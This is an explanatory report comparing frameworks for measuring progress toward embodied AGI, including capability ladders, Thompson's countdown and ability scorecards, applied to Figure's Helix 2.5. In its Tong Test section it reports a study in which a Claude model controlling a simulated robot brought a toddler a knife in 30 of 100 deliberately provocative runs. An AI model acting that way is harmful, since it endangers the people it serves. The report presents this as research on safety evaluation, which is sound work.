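The standard is demanding because it compares systems with skilled adults. To be competent at translation, a system must match an average translator, which is much harder than beating an average person who speaks only one language. A general system must meet this standard on most of a wide range of tasks.

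Those tasks include learning new skills but are non-physical, as *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) shows in its copy of the grid. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general but isn't a prerequisite.

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five degrees of generality because they object to classifying AI systems as either narrow or general. Their objection is especially relevant to robots, since a machine that does three household chores and one that does three hundred might both count as narrow, although the second would be far closer to embodied AGI.

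The rows also need more detail before anyone can apply them consistently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the grid doesn't fully specify how percentiles translate into levels and has no established procedure for changing the levels or benchmarks. DeepMind is also still involved in selecting the benchmarks and certifying the results. Burnell and colleagues present their proposal for testing separate cognitive abilities as building on this framework.

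*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) suggests replacing verbal levels with numerical gates. Its method groups tests into families, such as reasoning or tool use. A system $\pi$ reaches level $\ell$ only if

$$F_f(\pi) \geq \theta_{f,\ell} \quad \text{for every family } f$$

where $F_f(\pi)$ is the system's worst result on any set of tests in the family and $\theta_{f,\ell}$ is the minimum for that level. Scores must also hold up when testers alter the tasks. If the minimum were 60% in every family, a robot with 95% for tidying and 40% for laundry would fail. Two judges with the same results would always agree on the level, but somebody still has to choose the tests and the minimums.

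### Wang and Sun's levels of embodied AGI

*Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) starts from the physical goal that the DeepMind grid leaves out. It defines embodied AGI as embodied AI that interacts in a human-like way and performs diverse, open-ended real-world tasks as well as people do. Its five levels, inspired by those for self-driving cars, depend on four capabilities.

| Level | Generalises to | Senses and outputs | Real-time response | Human-like cognition |
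|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1: single tasks | Unseen environments | Partial | No | No |
| L2: combined tasks | Similar tasks | Partial | No | No |
| L3: many kinds of task | Limited task types | Full | Partial | No |
| L4: highly general | Open tasks | Full | Yes | Partial |
| L5: all-purpose | Open tasks | Full | Yes | Yes |

An L1 robot might grasp objects reliably in different rooms but need a person to break a larger job into steps. An L2 robot can break the job into steps itself, such as grasping a vegetable and then cutting it, but it can only use skills from a predefined library. An L3 robot can handle very different kinds of task and adapt when someone changes the instructions halfway through. An L4 robot can also do many tasks it has never encountered. L5 adds self-awareness, an understanding of social relationships, and memory that keeps developing with experience.

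In May 2025 Wang and Sun placed existing robots between L1 and L2. GraspVLA could grasp objects under varied lighting and against varied backgrounds, but it couldn't do anything else. Figure's first Helix model came close to L2 because it could split instructions into smaller tasks and use two robots together. Wang and Sun saw little progress toward L3 because most models couldn't hear and had to finish processing an instruction before acting.

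The ladder is awkward to apply because the capabilities don't necessarily develop together. A deaf robot that could do almost any household job would fall short of L3 because it lacked a full set of senses. *From Screens to Scenes* (2025), which has its own five levels for embodied AI, acknowledges that a system may be at different levels in different respects. Wang and Sun's requirement for self-awareness is also hard to justify in a measure of practical ability and would be hard to test. They don't require a mechanism to stop the robot from carrying out dangerous intentions until L5, though households would surely want one much earlier.

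### The Tong Test

In *The Tong Test*, named after the Chinese character for "general", Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) include values as well as abilities in their ladder of levels. They argue that a general machine must deal with situations that nobody listed in advance, so examiners should put it in a changing environment with objects and other agents. Their platform is a virtual environment that people can join through virtual-reality headsets.

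A task consists of a set of acceptable starting states and a set of acceptable end states, such as an empty cup and a full one. The platform can produce unlimited tasks by varying the objects, the room and the people. It generates new scenes for each test so that systems can't just learn the old ones.

The test covers vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning, with five levels for each. Cleaning a table, for example, might require level 2 in vision and level 3 in motor skills. A system's level in each ability is the level of the hardest task it can complete. Values are a sixth dimension, with levels running from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group, so the result is six numbers.

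To test values, examiners watch what the system does without instructions. If a cup is close to the edge of a table, a system that moves it to safety shows some concern for preventing harm, but one that leaves it there may not have noticed it. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models nearly always behaved well in written scenarios, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, though this isn't a typical rate because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures. A value score based on such runs would measure perception as well as values, so developers couldn't tell from the score which problem to fix.

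Peng and colleagues also argue that no fixed number of tasks can make a system general, because if 100 aren't enough, 101 won't be either. Taken literally, this would rule out every test, including theirs, and they accept that examiners can only use a finite number of tasks. A better justification for their platform is that a random sample of tasks from a very large pool can give evidence about the whole pool, as a poll does about an electorate.

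### How the ladders compare

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) ranks robots by how much they need people. At L0 a person controls every movement. At L2 the robot completes one predefined task while someone watches, ready to take over. At L3 it follows spoken or written instructions through several steps, and a person has to step in only when it asks. At L4 nobody needs to be on site, and at L5 people only state their goals and preferences. The survey places VLAs at L3 and finds no evidence of sustained, unattended L4 operation across a broad range of work.

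| Ladder | What moves a system up | Who decides | Are the levels testable? | Do values count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Outperforming more skilled adults, across more tasks | No independent body | Yes, after someone chooses tasks and a human sample | No |
| Wang and Sun | More varied tasks, fuller senses, faster responses and human-like cognition | Whoever applies the descriptions | The lower levels mostly are, but self-awareness is a problem | Partly, through social understanding and safety at L5 |
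| Tong Test | Completing harder tasks in any of six dimensions | The designers, who assign levels to tasks | Yes, if examiners agree on tasks for each level | Yes, as a separate dimension |
| *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* | Needing less human involvement | Whoever applies the descriptions | Mostly, by recording when people step in | Not separately |

The same level number means different things on different ladders. VLAs reached L3 on the ladder based on human involvement, but a VLA that takes in only images and text wouldn't reach Wang and Sun's L3, which requires a full set of senses. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertisement for an "L3 robot" that doesn't name the ladder.

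### Placing Helix 2.5

Helix 2.5 is a good system to try on all four ladders because Figure published clear pass conditions and results from many attempts. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 attempts, or 56%. A version with the same task data but no pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour had a 9% success rate.

Helix 2.5 can't count as general on the DeepMind grid because its three chores are physical, but it might count as an emerging narrow system. The grid's higher levels compare systems with skilled adults, but it's unclear whether a skilled bed-maker means a hotel cleaner or anyone who makes a bed each morning. Helix 2.5 would probably fall below the 50th percentile of either group, because most adults can fold a towel nearly every time. It may not reach even the "emerging" level if an unskilled person would succeed more often.

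Its success in unfamiliar homes fits Wang and Sun's L1, but they also require an L1 robot to do its task reliably, and 56% may not be reliable enough. The case for L2 depends on what counts as one system. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean-language summary, explains that Figure made a separate policy for each of the three chores from one base model. A judge might regard these as one versatile robot or as three L1 robots that share a body. The second reading would be close to the switch statement that Adams and his co-authors warned about. The summary also notes that the homes and objects were new to the robot, but the chores were not.

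On the ladder based on human involvement, completing long chores in varied homes suggests L3. But L3 robots don't need constant supervision, and Figure's rule about safety interventions implies that someone was ready to step in, as at L2. To show that its robots reach L3, Figure would need to report how they perform without supervision.

We can't score Helix 2.5 on the Tong Test without running the test. Its value score would have to stay blank, because Figure told the robot what to do and so didn't learn what it would do unprompted. Its motor score might be quite good, because the Tong Test credits the hardest task a system can complete. The 183 failures that cast doubt on L1 might not lower it at all.

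How advanced a robot seems depends heavily on the kind of evidence a judge prefers. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) used GPT Astra to direct a humanoid in a kitchen it had never seen. The model worked out the steps for tidying up and chose from a library of skills such as walking, picking up objects and opening drawers. This matches Wang and Sun's description of L2 almost exactly, including the limited library, so HomeBody looks more advanced than Helix 2.5 on their ladder. But Figure's 420 attempts are much better evidence of how often a robot succeeds than HomeBody's kitchen demonstrations.

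## Keeping a running percentage, as Alan Thompson's countdown does

In September 2026 Alan Thompson raised his countdown to AGI from 98% to 99% in response to Figure's household trial of Helix 2.5. The countdown is a single percentage that he adjusts when he thinks the news justifies a change, so he didn't have to choose a level or check a robot against a level's description. No other running percentage for embodied AGI has such a detailed public record. Its entries go back to 2017, so anyone can check what the number meant at each point.

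### How an entry moves the percentage

*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* is a web page that logs events, newest first. Each entry has a month, a short summary and usually some links. Thompson labels it with either a percentage or the word INFO, which he uses for news that doesn't change the count. Many recent entries end with a note explaining the label. In September 2026, for example, GPT-6 Astra drove a real Toyota around a course of cones on its second attempt. Thompson noted that an average person can drive, but he didn't change the percentage because the course was slow and a supervisor was ready to brake.

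Thompson has not published a formula for how many percentage points each advance adds. Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play Atari games, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, added eight. OpenAI's video generator Sora added four, and Helix 2.5 added one.

The countdown can also rise without a new ability. In January 2026, Thompson raised it one point to 97% after Google and Boston Dynamics announced a partnership that aimed to put Gemini models into the Atlas humanoid. Thompson (2026) reported the increase in the newsletter *The Memo*. He has never lowered the percentage.

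| Date | Reading | What Thompson logged |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3, a language model |
| May 2022 | 39% | Gato |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| January 2024 | 64% | A robot making coffee, with no change to the count |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, which controls humanoids |
| September 2026 | 99% | Helix 2.5 |

The countdown was still at 99% when Thompson updated the page on 11 November 2026.

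### Passing milestones before meeting them

Thompson published conditions for three points on the scale. At around 50%, AI would be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. At around 60%, a language model would run an autonomous robot that could move and handle objects. At around 80%, a machine would pass the coffee test.

He repeated the second condition when he logged GPT-4 in March 2023, writing that the countdown "requires physical embodiment to get to 60%". But in December 2023 he raised it from 56% to 61% because Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Boston Dynamics had connected ChatGPT to its four-legged Spot robot that October, which might satisfy a loose reading of the condition, though Thompson had added only one point for Spot.

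The coffee milestone is a clearer failure. In September 2024 Thompson raised the countdown from 76% to 81% because of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that got full marks on his own difficult prompts. The same month, he logged a video of 1X's NEO humanoid making filter coffee in an unfamiliar house. He called this the coffee test, but put a question mark after the part about finding and using the available tools, and he didn't change the percentage. His table of human abilities has a cross for coffee in both 2024 and 2025. He declared the test fulfilled only when Helix 2.5 appeared, two years after the countdown passed 80%.

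The truthfulness milestone took even longer. The countdown reached 50% in June 2023 with a relevant entry, about a Harvard technique for steering a model's internal activity toward truthful answers. But Thompson's table marks truthfulness as unmet in every year until 2026, and he didn't declare the milestone cleared until October of that year, after a test of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Argon couldn't answer a question correctly, it made something up 15% of the time and otherwise admitted that it didn't know. To show that this met the human standard, Thompson cited research on how often people lie, which is a different failing from being confidently wrong.

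By Thompson's account, machines met the condition for 80% when the countdown was at 98%, and the condition for 50% when it was at 99%. Someone who saw 81% in 2024 and looked up the milestones would have wrongly concluded that robots could make coffee in strangers' kitchens.

### Why the countdown slowed

The countdown rose 24 points in the 11 months from January to December 2024, then only 10 in the 19 months to July 2026. On these figures, progress seems to have slowed to a quarter of its earlier speed.

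However, the kind of progress Thompson was counting had changed. Entries about physical robots contributed only two of the 24 points in 2024, and most of the others came from models that worked with language, mathematics or video. Between December 2024 and September 2026, robots contributed nine of the 11 points. There were few tests left on which language models still trailed the average person. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which nine ordinary people had averaged 83.7%. Thompson wrote that average people no longer reliably did better than the best models on any public text-only benchmark.

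Thompson had also used up most of the scale before robots became capable. Since April 2025 every increase has been a single point, the smallest step the countdown shows. In October 2026 he said a Google method that lets a model keep learning without forgetting addressed "one of the last missing pieces", and he left the countdown at 99%, where the only step left was to declare AGI.

Several readers had used the early entries to predict when the countdown would reach 100%. Thompson still has their forecasts on his page.

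| Forecast made | Reader and method | Predicted date | Countdown by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, using GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | BeginningInfluence55, polynomial regression | October 2026 | 99% |
| October 2023 | SecretMan, a chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | Dennis Xiloj, using GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

All four dates passed without the countdown reaching 100%. Xiloj's second forecast was the worst, although it used six more months of entries than the first. The countdown had risen by more than ten points since the first forecast, and extending that rise made the predicted date almost six months earlier. These were forecasts of when Thompson would decide to write "100%", so he could have made any of them come true.

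### The last two points

Thompson told his subscribers in August 2026 that he had raised the countdown to 98% because of Gemini Robotics 2. DeepMind's new models could control a whole humanoid, but their results with small objects were mixed. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts to seal a ziplock bag. In his log, Thompson wrote that 36% was below the reliability of a median human. He left the furniture test open because turning fasteners is one of the main movements it requires.

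Thompson was more generous in September, when he accepted Helix 2.5 as fulfilling the coffee test "at scale" after it succeeded in 56% of its attempts. Figure's trial was better evidence than most of the log contains, and 爱范儿 reports that the evaluation was blind. But 56% is below the reliability of a median human, so Helix 2.5 should have failed by the standard he had applied to the light bulb.

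It also never made coffee, and according to 腾讯科技, Figure put the objects for each chore in place before every attempt. Thompson counted the trial because a humanoid had walked into a strange home and immediately got to work. That is an important part of the coffee test, but a robot also has to find the coffee and work out how to use somebody else's machine.

The rule for the final point has changed too. In September Thompson said it required assembly tasks with many steps "at average-human reliability". In October he wrote that "a single demonstration" would be enough. A robot that assembled one bookcase in twenty attempts would satisfy the second rule but not the first. He also wrote that no single platform has to do everything. An industrial arm that assembles a wardrobe could therefore earn the final point even if a humanoid did the housework, although Thompson defines AGI as a machine,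 in the singular. His table already has a tick for furniture in 2026, although his notes still described it as open in November.

A further problem is that abilities haven't arrived in the order Thompson expected. He keeps a separate 50-item checklist for superintelligence, which he defines as expert-level performance in practically any field. In January 2026 he expected none of the items to move until after AGI. By 24 May he had moved the count from 0 to 2, with AGI at 97%, so machines had begun to meet his conditions for superintelligence before they could do everything an average person can.

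### What the countdown does well

The countdown still has advantages over many barometers. Thompson updates it within weeks of an important result, whereas a research group might take a year to publish new scores. It also takes embodiment into account. Thompson is unusually open about his method. He gives a reason for each step and keeps old milestones and failed forecasts public. Readers can see the inconsistencies above only because he published these details.

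Those details are often more useful than the percentage. In September 2026, for instance, Thompson logged a test based on IKEA furniture. The research group Epoch AI had assembled a shoe rack, a bed frame and a chest of drawers, making deliberate mistakes and taking 60 photographs along the way. AI models had to use the manual to find the mistakes or explain the next step. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, while the best score ten months earlier was 28%. Thompson explains in his summary that Astra only looked at photographs, though his headline could give the impression that it had built the furniture.

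In the same entry he reported that Astra, controlling a pair of physical robot arms, put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but succeeded in only 10% of insertions requiring millimetre precision. Those two results are much more useful than "99%" for understanding why robots can't yet assemble a wardrobe.

### Comparison with the Hendrycks scores

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57% on their scorecard of ten cognitive abilities. Thompson gave GPT-4 48%, which is 21 points higher. He compares their GPT-5 score with the 88% he gave o3, which he considers the comparable model behind GPT-5's thinking mode, a difference of 31 points.

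This is the opposite of what one would expect from their definitions. Thompson's machine must be able to act in the physical world, which should make a high score harder to get, while the scorecard leaves out physical skills. His use of an average person as the standard, where Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated one, might explain part of the difference. But the two percentages also measure different things. The scorecard totals what one model can do, so GPT-5 lost ten points because it couldn't store new long-term memories. Thompson's 48% was where the whole countdown stood when GPT-4 arrived. It included 10 points for the early theorists of computing and neural networks, such as Alan Turing, and 10 for the 2017 invention of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models.

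In October 2025 Thompson published a reply to the scorecard. He argued that it moved the goalposts by using a well-educated adult as the standard, and that an intelligence which can't interact with the physical world isn't general. The second argument is reasonable, but it doesn't support his higher figures. GPT-4 and GPT-5 had no bodies, so adding physical abilities to the scorecard would almost certainly have lowered their scores.

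He also accused the paper of bias because its authors include a long-time critic of AI. That accusation matters less than it would for a figure based on judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks that anyone can give to a model by hand. A sceptic can repeat those tasks and dispute the 57%, but cannot recalculate the 88%.

### Rules for a checkable percentage

A running percentage could keep the countdown's advantages and still be checkable if its keeper followed a few rules:

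- **Give each ability a fixed number of points in advance,** and award them only when a machine meets the condition. Gemini Ultra's exam result could then never have earned the points set aside for a robot.
- **State the success rate and the number of attempts.** Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, has suggested a threshold of 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings, using voice commands alone. It still needs a list of tasks, but it would prevent a keeper from rejecting 36% and accepting 56% without explanation.
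- **Decide whether one machine must have all the abilities.**
- **Count results only.** A partnership would earn nothing until its robot did something new.
- **Take points away** if a result doesn't hold up.
- **Ask a second person to score the same events** without seeing the first person's numbers, then publish both sets.
- **Recalculate the old readings whenever the abilities or points change,** so that the whole series follows the same rules.

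Thompson already has most of what he needs for the first rule. His table lists 15 abilities of an average person, including working memory, hearing, smell and making coffee, and shows which AI had in each period. If every ability counts equally, the percentage is the share of the 15 that AI has.

| Column in Thompson's table | Abilities ticked | Share of 15 | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 47% | 48% at its release |
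| Gemini, 2023 | 8 | 53% | 64% at the end of the year |
| Language model with a robot, 2024 | 10 | 67% | 88% at the end of the year |
| 2025 | 11 | 73% | 96% at the end of the year |
| 2026 | 14, or 13 without furniture | 93% or 87% | 99% in November |

The two methods give almost the same percentage for GPT-4, but by the end of 2025 they differ by 23 points. Giving every item equal points is crude, since a sense of smell counts as much as the ability to assemble furniture. Still, two people who agree on the ticks will always get the same percentage, and someone who thinks 93% is too high can say which tick is wrong.

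## Scoring separate abilities and weighting them

Anyone who builds an ability scorecard has to decide which abilities to include and how much each should count. Hendrycks and colleagues took their abilities from research on the human mind, as did a team at Google DeepMind. That research doesn't provide weights, so the scorecard's builder still has to choose them.

### From a theory of abilities to a total

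Hendrycks and colleagues started from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of test results. Psychologists gave many people many different tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who can repeat long lists of digits can usually repeat long lists of words, so both tests probably depend on short-term memory.

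The resulting map has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a maze for a way out, at the bottom. Almost all major one-on-one intelligence tests now follow this map, at least loosely.

Hendrycks and colleagues used the map to score models as a percentage. They derived ten domains from its middle layer, gave each domain 10 points, and divided those points among narrower abilities. For each ability, they wrote sample tasks, many adapted from tests for people. A grader decides how many points a model has earned for each ability, and the model's score is the sum.

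| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
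| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name a colour as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The scorecard specifies tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, and developers can't simply train a model on the answers. But two graders may award different points to the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect people to publish their own estimates.

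The weights inside a domain also affect the score. GPT-5 scored 6 out of 10 for hearing. It earned all 4 points for recognising speech and 2 of the 3 for its own voice, but none for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping a rhythm or judging music, which are worth a point each. If all five abilities had counted equally, it would have scored about 3.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable. The choice makes a large difference for GPT-5, which earned 97% of the available points in knowledge, literacy and mathematics but only 40% in the other seven domains. Giving those three domains half the total weight would raise its score to 68%.

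### No official score for newer models

In August 2026, the Hendrycks project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which appeared in November, also took its machine scores from the original paper. The 57% score belongs to a 2025 model, so it isn't a reliable estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4, a model from earlier in 2026, would beat GPT-5's score with a suitable harness, especially on memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100%. He also guesses that 100% wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test.

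Memory would be the hardest domain to rescore. A harness can let a model keep notes between conversations, which might help it recall last week's shopping list. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. One of their examples is filling a model's working memory with old material because it can't store anything permanently. Depending on how strict they are, graders might give notes anything from no credit to several points. Whether a robot relied on notes or permanent memory would matter much less to a household, as long as it remembered where things were kept.

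### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues also divide general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

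The two lists overlap but group abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat general knowledge as a separate domain, whereas Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind put it under memory. Speed makes up a tenth of the total score in the Hendrycks list. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed for every faculty, but they don't count it as a faculty because it partly depends on hardware and network connections.

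In this procedure, a system first takes private tests that an independent body has checked, with several formats for each faculty. A large sample of adults then takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators report the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, with the uncertainty. A system might outperform 90% of people in reasoning but only 15% in learning. Readers would see both figures because the scores are not combined into a total.

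Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. This standard is stricter than it seems, because a typical adult is below the median on at least one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. They are related, so the real share would be higher.

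The paper illustrates the method with three hypothetical systems and gives no scores for real ones. Many of the tests didn't exist yet, so Google ran a competition for new ones on Kaggle, its site for data-science contests. The competition had five tracks, taken from Burnell and colleagues' framework: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google accepted entries from 17 March to 16 April 2026, offered $200,000 in prizes and scheduled the results for 1 June. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian, 2026) describes one entry, a benchmark for executive functions.

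The competition could provide only part of what the framework needs. Entrants tested their benchmarks on leading AI models, but a cognitive profile also needs results from a representative sample of people. None of the five tracks covered perception or generation, the faculties a robot most directly needs to see and use its hands.

### How each treats perception, movement and the body

Both teams count sight and hearing, but they differ on movement.

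| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 10% of the total | Part of perception |
| Hearing and speech | 10% of the total | Hearing is part of perception, and speaking is part of generation |
| Touch and smell | Left out | Mentioned as useful, but without specific abilities to test |
| Moving a body | Left out, though moving a pointer is worth 1% | Motor control, part of generation |
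| Physical understanding | Some questions and video tasks, and one about closing a zip | Intuitive physics, part of memory |

The theory behind the Hendrycks scorecard includes bodily abilities that the scorecard omits. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists 16 broad abilities from an earlier version of the theory's map of abilities and explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six. Five concern the body: smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, movement speed and movement skill. Restoring those five at the same weight as the other ten, and giving a bodiless model zero for each, would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to 38% and GPT-4's from 27% to 18%.

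The zip task is close to robotics. The model looks at a picture of a suitcase and chooses the path the zip should follow to close it, but doesn't have to physically move the zip. This task, mental rotation, folding shapes and reading charts are together worth 2 points.

Burnell and colleagues define motor control as the ability to control a body or robotic actuators. They separate it from deciding what to do, using the example of a tennis player who picks the right shot but plays it badly. This distinction is useful in robotics because engineers need to know whether a robot dropped a cup because of a bad plan or a bad grip. But the framework groups motor control with writing, speech, computer control and tool use under one faculty, generation, and leaves open how to combine them. A system that writes very well could therefore get a good score for generation even if it couldn't hold a spoon.

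*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same psychological theory and avoids this problem. It gives each domain 0, 0.5 or 1, averages the cognitive domains, and scores sensory and motor ability separately, so readers can see how well the machine moves. But three possible scores are too few to show gradual improvement.

### Objections to using a map of human abilities

Psychologists have argued about the general factor at the top of the map for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence to explain it. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's scores across a set of tests. Hardly anyone disputes this pattern, but several theories explain it without a single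 underlying ability:

- **Sampling:** each test uses many small mental processes, and any two tests are likely to share some of them.
- **Process overlap:** many tests rely on the same few processes, such as controlling attention.
- **Mutualism:** abilities help one another develop. Reading builds vocabulary, for instance, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier.

This dispute doesn't much weaken the Hendrycks total, which adds up scores for separate abilities without estimating a general factor. People could criticize the choice of domains even if psychologists agreed on what causes the factor.

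A more serious objection is that categories based on human abilities may not fit machines. Examiners can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities are correlated. A child who can repeat seven digits can probably remember a short list of errands. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that is very unusual in people. When abilities are this uneven, a good result on one memory task may be weak evidence of performance on others.

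Krakauer looked for a general factor in AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. On five benchmarks, a single component accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models. Some of that is because newer models are better at everything, and the figure fell to 77% when he removed the trend over time. He also cites an earlier study of 591 models by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in which the figure was 66%.

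The general factor may be weakening as models become more specialised. Across four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

Krakauer's groups of benchmarks are more relevant to the scorecard. After he removed the general component, competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science questions, and primary-school arithmetic grouped with writing short programs. The map of human abilities would put both kinds of mathematics in the same domain. This result is also provisional, since it comes from only 19 models, but it is a reason to doubt that abilities cluster in machines as they do in people. All the benchmarks were for language models, so they offer no evidence about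 how a robot's abilities cluster.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply mainly that the theory is the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and they refer readers to other authors for its limitations. They present the uneven scores of current models as a finding, and scoring models on the theory's human abilities makes that unevenness visible. Burnell and colleagues concede more, saying that some human abilities will likely be irrelevant to machines and that machines already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They want to measure what a system can do regardless of how it does it, and they call their list a starting point.

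These replies are good enough if the aim is to compare a machine with a person, because a list of what people can do is a sensible checklist even if the machine works quite differently. They are less convincing if someone uses the scores to predict how a machine will cope with an unfamiliar job. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

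Psychology also provides little guidance on how to weight and combine the scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their domains from a theory they can't rewrite to suit themselves, but points out that they still decide how to adapt the tests, weight the domains and combine the results.

### Three averages of the same robot

In an ordinary average, a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and warn that a system could score 90% while being unable to form any lasting memories. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

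Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the average instead. He uses the generalised mean, a family of averages that includes the ordinary one:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

- $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$.
- $n$ is the number of abilities.
- $p$ is an exponent that sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses.

When $p = 1$, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, so a one-point gain in any score raises the result by the same amount. As $p$ falls, low scores have more influence. At $p = -1$ the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score. The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, where the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of the $n$ scores, replaces it.

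Consider a household robot with these five success rates:

| Ability | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects | 0.95 |
| Following instructions | 0.90 |
| Moving between rooms | 0.80 |
| Grasping unfamiliar objects | 0.30 |
| Folding cloth | 0.05 |

The arithmetic mean of the robot's five scores is 3.00 ÷ 5, or 0.60. The geometric mean is the fifth root of their product, 0.01026, which is 0.40. The harmonic mean is 5 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, 26.75, which is 0.19. Depending on the average used, the same robot can appear to be more than halfway to full marks or less than a fifth of the way there.

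The average also affects what developers want to improve. For example, they might have time either to make instruction-following perfect or to raise the cloth-folding score from 0.05 to 0.15.

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original robot | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Perfect at following instructions | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Better at folding cloth | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

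Under the arithmetic mean, the developers may as well choose whichever is cheaper. The other averages strongly favour the cloth.

The appropriate average depends on how the robot's jobs combine its abilities. If each job needs only one ability and all five kinds of job are equally common, the arithmetic mean correctly predicts that the robot will complete 60% of them. But a job such as fetching an unfamiliar towel from another room and folding it needs all five abilities. If failures are independent, the probabilities multiply and the robot will succeed about once in a hundred attempts, far less often than even the harmonic mean would suggest.

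### How the coherence measure changes the published totals

Fourati doesn't choose a single exponent. He calculates the mean for every $p$ from −1 to 1, plots the results as a curve, and uses the average height of the curve as the score:

$$\text{AGI}_{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

AUC stands for "area under the curve". A system with equal scores in every ability has a flat curve, so its AUC equals its ordinary average. The household robot would score about 0.40, close to its geometric mean.

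Fourati applied this to the Hendrycks domain scores, using a total of 58% for GPT-5.

| Model | Arithmetic, $p=1$ | $p=0.5$ | Geometric, $p=0$ | Harmonic, $p=-1$ | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

The area score makes GPT-5 look much further from AGI, mostly because of its zero for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues' imaginary system, which also gets zero for storing memories but full marks for everything else, would fall from 90% to about 38%.

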